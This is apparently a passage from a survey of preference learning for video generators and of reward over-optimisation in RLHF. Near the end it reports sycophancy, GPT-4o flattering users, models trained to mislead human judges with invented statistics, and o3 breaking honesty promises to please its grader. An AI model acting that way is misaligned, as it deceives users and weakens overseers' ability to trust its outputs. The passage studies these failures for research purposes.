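Another experiment restricted PRFL to one part of the denoising process. The first column of results is the share of clips with noticeable movement, and the second is an automatic score for correct anatomy.

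| Steps trained | Clips with movement | Anatomy | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| First third | 51% | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| Middle third | 51% | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| Last third | 44% | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| All | 68% | 94.7 | 89.6 |

Training only the last third of the steps, which is all that pixel scoring allows, doubled the share of clips with movement and improved anatomy more than training either of the other thirds did. Training only the early steps added the least overall. The benefit of latent scoring seems to come from training the whole process, not from the early steps in particular.

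Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, developed a more accurate latent reward model. Excluding ties, it predicted 87% of human choices on Jie Liu and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 74% for VideoAlign and 69% for PRFL's reward model. Some of the improvement came from training pairs that needed no annotator. In 12,000 pairs, the team automatically labeled a real video as better than a generated one, and in 5,000 more, they labeled a clip made in many steps as better than one made in one to four steps. Without the real videos, accuracy with ties included fell from 72% to 65%.

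A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from such easy pairs, because it can tell real video from generated video by superficial traces. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the score gap on the harder pairs, and an easy pair stops affecting training once its gap exceeds that average. Removing this limit cut accuracy by ten points, more than removing the real videos did.

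They then used the reward model while training a generator to work in fewer steps. In a human evaluation, the four-step generator won 42% and lost 19% of comparisons against a four-step version trained without the reward model, with the rest tied. Against a PRFL model that ran its network 80 times per clip, it won 27% and lost 25%. The preferences therefore helped offset the quality a generator usually loses when it takes fewer steps.

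### When the clip has sound

Newer generators, including Seedance 2.0 from 2026, produce sound and picture together. A clip can have a beautiful picture and clear audio and still be wrong, for example if a door slams and the bang comes a second later. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VA-Judger* that separate scores for picture and sound miss this kind of failure. They collected about 10,300 human comparisons of clips with sound. In most pairs, the same model made both clips from the same prompt with different random noise, so the clips were close in quality. Annotators chose the better clip and marked which of five qualities decided their choice: match to the prompt, match between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, or completeness.

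Existing automatic measures barely predicted these choices. Seven common ones identified the preferred clip between 50% and 57% of the time, and combining them raised this to 59%. On clips from commercial models, the standard measure of audio quality was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance.

VA-Judger is a language model that takes video and audio as input. It scores both clips on the five qualities, explains each score and picks a winner. Its training used the annotators' reasons as well as their choices. Half the reward was for picking the right clip, and half for giving that clip the higher score on the qualities the annotator had marked. This discourages a model from guessing the winner and inventing reasons. VA-Judger agreed with people on 68% of all test pairs, and on 63% of pairs from commercial models that it hadn't seen in training.

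That accuracy was modest but enough to train a generator. For each prompt, the open model LTX-2 made eight clips, and VA-Judger compared all 28 possible pairs. Each clip's scores were averaged over its seven comparisons, which cancels out some of the random errors. The audio score trained the part of the network that produces sound, the video score trained the part that produces the picture, and the other three scores trained both.

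Twenty people then chose between three versions of LTX-2 on 200 prompts. They picked the one trained with VA-Judger 62% of the time, one trained on a combination of automatic measures 28% of the time, and the original 10% of the time. The VA-Judger version did worse than the original on an automatic measure of timing errors between sound and picture, scoring 0.59 against 0.43, where lower is better. The version trained on automatic measures scored 0.23, but its reward had included this measure. The overall choices don't show whether the measure is a poor guide to what people notice or whether people accepted worse timing because the rest was better.

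### Finding the part of the clip that mattered

Training on a single score for a whole clip gives every part of the clip equal credit, as Diffusion-DPO does with a picture. This is even less efficient for video, because a clip has many more parts and a mistake may last only a few frames.

*Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) locates the relevant parts with an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, without further training. Before training the video generator, a language model turns each prompt into five yes/no questions, such as whether dark sunglasses are visible on the face. Qwen answers each question about the clip, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. A probability of 90% gives a reward of −0.11, and 50% gives −0.69. The clip's score is the average reward over the five questions, and GRPO compares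 it with the scores of the other clips for that prompt.

The same calculation shows where to apply the update. Backpropagation measures how much a small change to each part of the clip would change Qwen's answer, and Wang and colleagues weight each part's update by the size of this effect. Suppose a clip has 100 parts and the face covers four of them. The face would get 4% of the update with equal weights, but 40% if each of its four parts had a weight of 10%.

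They tested the method on a later version of HunyuanVideo, using VBench-2.0, a set of automatic tests on which the untrained model scored 54.1:

| How training divided the credit | Score |
|---|---|
| Equally | 54.5 |
| By frame | 56.5 |
| By small region, from Qwen's answers | 57.7 |
| By small region, from an image-recognition network | 55.5 |
| By small region, with the weights shuffled | 53.7 |

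Training with equal credit barely improved the model here, so nearly all the improvement depended on the weights. Training with shuffled weights made the model worse than no training, which is good evidence that the locations matter. In a blind comparison of how well clips matched their prompts, people preferred the weighted version 36% of the time and the equal-credit version 23% of the time, and called the rest ties.

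The weights identify where to change the clip but not in which direction. All five questions share the clip's overall score, so if a clip gets four things right, lacks the sunglasses and still beats its rivals, training also reinforces the region where the sunglasses should be. The method also depends on the judge. When the judge was a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters instead of 9 billion, the score fell to 51.9, below the untrained generator's.

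### Fewer human labels, more AI labels

Published collections of human labels for video are much smaller than the largest ones for text and pictures:

| Collection | What people judged | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Pairs of text responses | Over 1.4 million |
| HPDv3 | Pairs of pictures | 1.17 million |
| Lian and colleagues | Single clips, pass or fail | 300,000 |
| VideoAlign | Pairs of clips, on three qualities | About 182,000 |
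| Cheng and colleagues | Pairs of clips | 30,000 new, 17,390 from an existing dataset |
| Mi and colleagues | Single clips, good or bad | 24,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pairs of clips with sound | 10,300 |

The counts aren't strictly comparable, because one clip labeled on three qualities contains more information than one plain choice. *Seedance 1.0* doesn't report how many labels ByteDance collected, and other companies may also have large private collections.

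AI models can label some of the pairs, but they are much better at the easy cases. In a trial on 200 pairs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, so Huang and colleagues let it label 4,390 pairs in which one clip came from a clearly better generator. On 200 pairs of similar quality, it agreed only 60% of the time, so they paid people to choose between those clips and had Gemini write only the explanations. They kept just 4,436 of the explanations it wrote for 9,146 pairs, because the rest contradicted the annotators or had the wrong format.

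Wang and colleagues used no preference labels, but their questions only check whether a clip contains what the prompt describes. When two clips both contain it and differ only in how good they look, the generator learns little from the questions.

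## What goes wrong when a model is optimised hard against learned preferences?

Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Some mistakes arise because the reward model hasn't fully learned what people choose, and more labels can reduce those. Others come from the people, who may pick a long or flattering answer over a correct one. Even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would then reward the wrong answer.

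### Why score and quality come apart

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally across outputs. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs selects partly for quality and partly for a lucky error. If both follow a bell curve and the winner scores 4 points above average, its quality is only about 2 points above average, so choosing by score still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores.

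Quality starts to fall when the policy moves away from the outputs that the reward model learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model whose training pairs always favoured longer answers. The policy can then keep raising its score by writing answers longer than any in those pairs, even when the extra words no longer help. The reward model also scores some unfamiliar outputs too low, but these errors do less damage because training makes those outputs rarer.

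### A curve that rises and then falls

Tracking real preferences throughout training would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

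The smaller models' scores kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose average gold score is set to 0. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement.

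The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, then log d = 1.5, so the curve peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Beyond a KL divergence of 148, the policy is worse than it was before training. Larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 in this example moves the peak gold score from 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20 to 3.1 at a KL divergence of 106, so a modestly better reward model allows much more training.

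A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so making the policy larger didn't make over-optimisation worse.

Over-optimisation can also occur without reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it happens with DPO and when a developer generates many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. For the last method, Gao and colleagues found that the results followed the curve d(α − βd). They chose this formula after testing up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

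### How much training the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped, but they couldn't find a simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most we can learn from them is which of those responses is best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n responses is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly with n. The formula implies that K should be about log M. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one moves the policy further than that information can justify.

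In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels to train much smaller ones. With a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, √log M, where M is the number of labels, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing the number of labels 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. By the formula, this supports about twice the KL divergence and a gain about 40% larger.

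However, a developer can't simply use log M as the limit for a PPO run. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than selection does to reach the same improvement.

### Over-optimised pictures

Over-optimisation is often easy to see in pictures. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports training an image generator against the scorer HPS v2. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. Training against another scorer, UnifiedReward, made the pictures drift towards an unnaturally dark style. *PAST* (2026) also lists distorted structures, lost detail, uniform patterns and a lack of variety among the effects of this kind of training.

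*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes these failures to scorers that each measure only part of a picture's quality. HPS and PickScore mainly measure how appealing a picture looks, while others measure whether it contains what the prompt describes. A generator can raise one score while its pictures get worse in ways that scorer doesn't measure.

GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the spread of scores within each group. Four pictures scoring 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302 get the same training signals as the scores of 1, 5, 5 and 9 in the video example. Once most of the pictures are about equally good, the generator learns mainly from tiny score differences that may mean nothing. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares the pictures in pairs, which spreads the rewards out more, and reports that this suppresses the problem.

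Another remedy is to train against several scorers that measure different qualities, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) proposes. This helps only if the scorers make different mistakes and together cover what people care about. Even with five scorers, Hu and colleagues' generator may have followed some prompts slightly less closely after training. Adding scorers also won't preserve variety if each one judges a single picture at a time, because none can detect similarities between pictures.

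### Stopping sooner or improving the reward model

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping requires no extra training, but the reward model's score doesn't show when to stop, so people have to compare outputs from several stages of training. The timing doesn't need to be exact, at least in the example above, where stopping at a KL divergence of 9 or 36 instead of 20 loses only about 6% of the best gain. Testing abilities that the reward model doesn't measure also makes sense, since some of Oh and colleagues' training runs lost general knowledge and reasoning ability.

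Another option is to train several reward models and use their lowest score, so that an output with scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3 counts as 0.3. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed ensembles to reduce overoptimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later combined reward models from successive rounds of training. Averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. Taking the lowest score worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million. Neither method corrects mistakes that all the models share.

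Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's outputs has stronger support. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of relabelling, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it was still positive at that divergence. Training the policy's reward model on labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones.

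The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. They estimated that splitting the training into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score. At the peak in the example, a second round would add 1.24, a third another 0.73 and a fourth another 0.52.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, so larger models might recover more easily.

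Fresh labels are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly adjusts the reward model to be more accurate on the current policy's outputs, using only the existing labels. The resulting policy reached a higher final reward than standard PPO, which stopped improving early.

### When people prefer longer answers

None of these remedies helps if people choose the wrong output. Gao and colleagues couldn't detect this problem in their experiments because they defined the gold model's choices as correct.

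Length is the best-studied example. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B against a reward model with GRPO doubled the average length of its answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the rewards to account for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens. The Arena-Hard score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least roughly as large as with ordinary GRPO, so the extra length wasn't necessary for the improvement.

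But correcting for length can go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. An older reward model, DeBERTa, could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

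Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal numbers that separates long answers from short ones, then removing it. This didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2. The approach was much less suitable for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), which doesn't correspond to one simple direction.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Neither of these last two changes occurred without the penalty. Fein and colleagues had tested the same reward model and four others, and all five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated confidently than when they were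 hedged. With length penalised, sounding confident was probably the easiest remaining way to raise the score.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in reward models and found that none had enough reported evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select outputs, then checking the resulting outputs for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of pairs can't reveal the new bias, because it appears only in the outputs that optimisation produces.

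### How a slight preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a small bias in the labels into a large change in behaviour. Suppose that 57% of the time people choose the answer that agrees with a user's false belief, which is a score gap of 0.3. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 25% of the time when β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1, and 83% of the time when β is 0.1.

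One experiment tested how often public reward models favour responses that agree with a user's mistake. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and the reward models scored them. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

The researchers then had an ordinary model answer each question several times and kept the highest-scoring answer. As the number of attempts grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model favours, and doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

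One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 would keep agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite earlier work in which using a similar penalty to select the best of several answers reduced sycophancy. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

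Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels favour agreement more when annotators judge answers to their own prompts, as Meta's did for Llama 2.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

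The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal described earlier was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks the changes may have caused the problem in combination, and that user ratings probably made it worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The signal used ratings of single responses, so the incident isn't an example of training on preference pairs going wrong.

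Comparisons may have influenced the decision to release the model, though. Before a release, OpenAI tries a new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between responses shown side by side, and how much they use the model. In these tests, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

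The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

### Better at convincing people, no better at the task

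The users in that incident were judging whether they liked a response. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were trying to judge whether an answer was correct and were paid more for getting it right.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, which people had three minutes to judge. In the other, a model wrote a program, which experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to test. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer.

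| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, human judgments of answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the model's answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained model cited invented statistics that people found persuasive, and it contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which some of the wrong programs passed.

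Only the first row involves a reward model trained on human comparisons, and it is direct evidence that optimising for such comparisons can make wrong answers more convincing. The programming reward used no human labels. Wen and colleagues chose it because their evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

The time limit probably made the effect larger, since reading one of the passages in full would take about 15 minutes. But many annotators and voters also judge answers quickly. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, so the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning.

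### Learning what the grader wants

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing what models believed about their graders.

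Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

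| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader therefore had a much larger effect late in training. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training.

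These results are only indirect evidence about human preferences, because o3's graders were automated. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader, so a policy trained on human comparisons could in principle learn the same strategy. But they think the behaviour may depend on the setting, and that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks while using rough rules for pleasing users in ordinary chat. Applying their method to successive versions of a model trained only on human preferences would test this directly.
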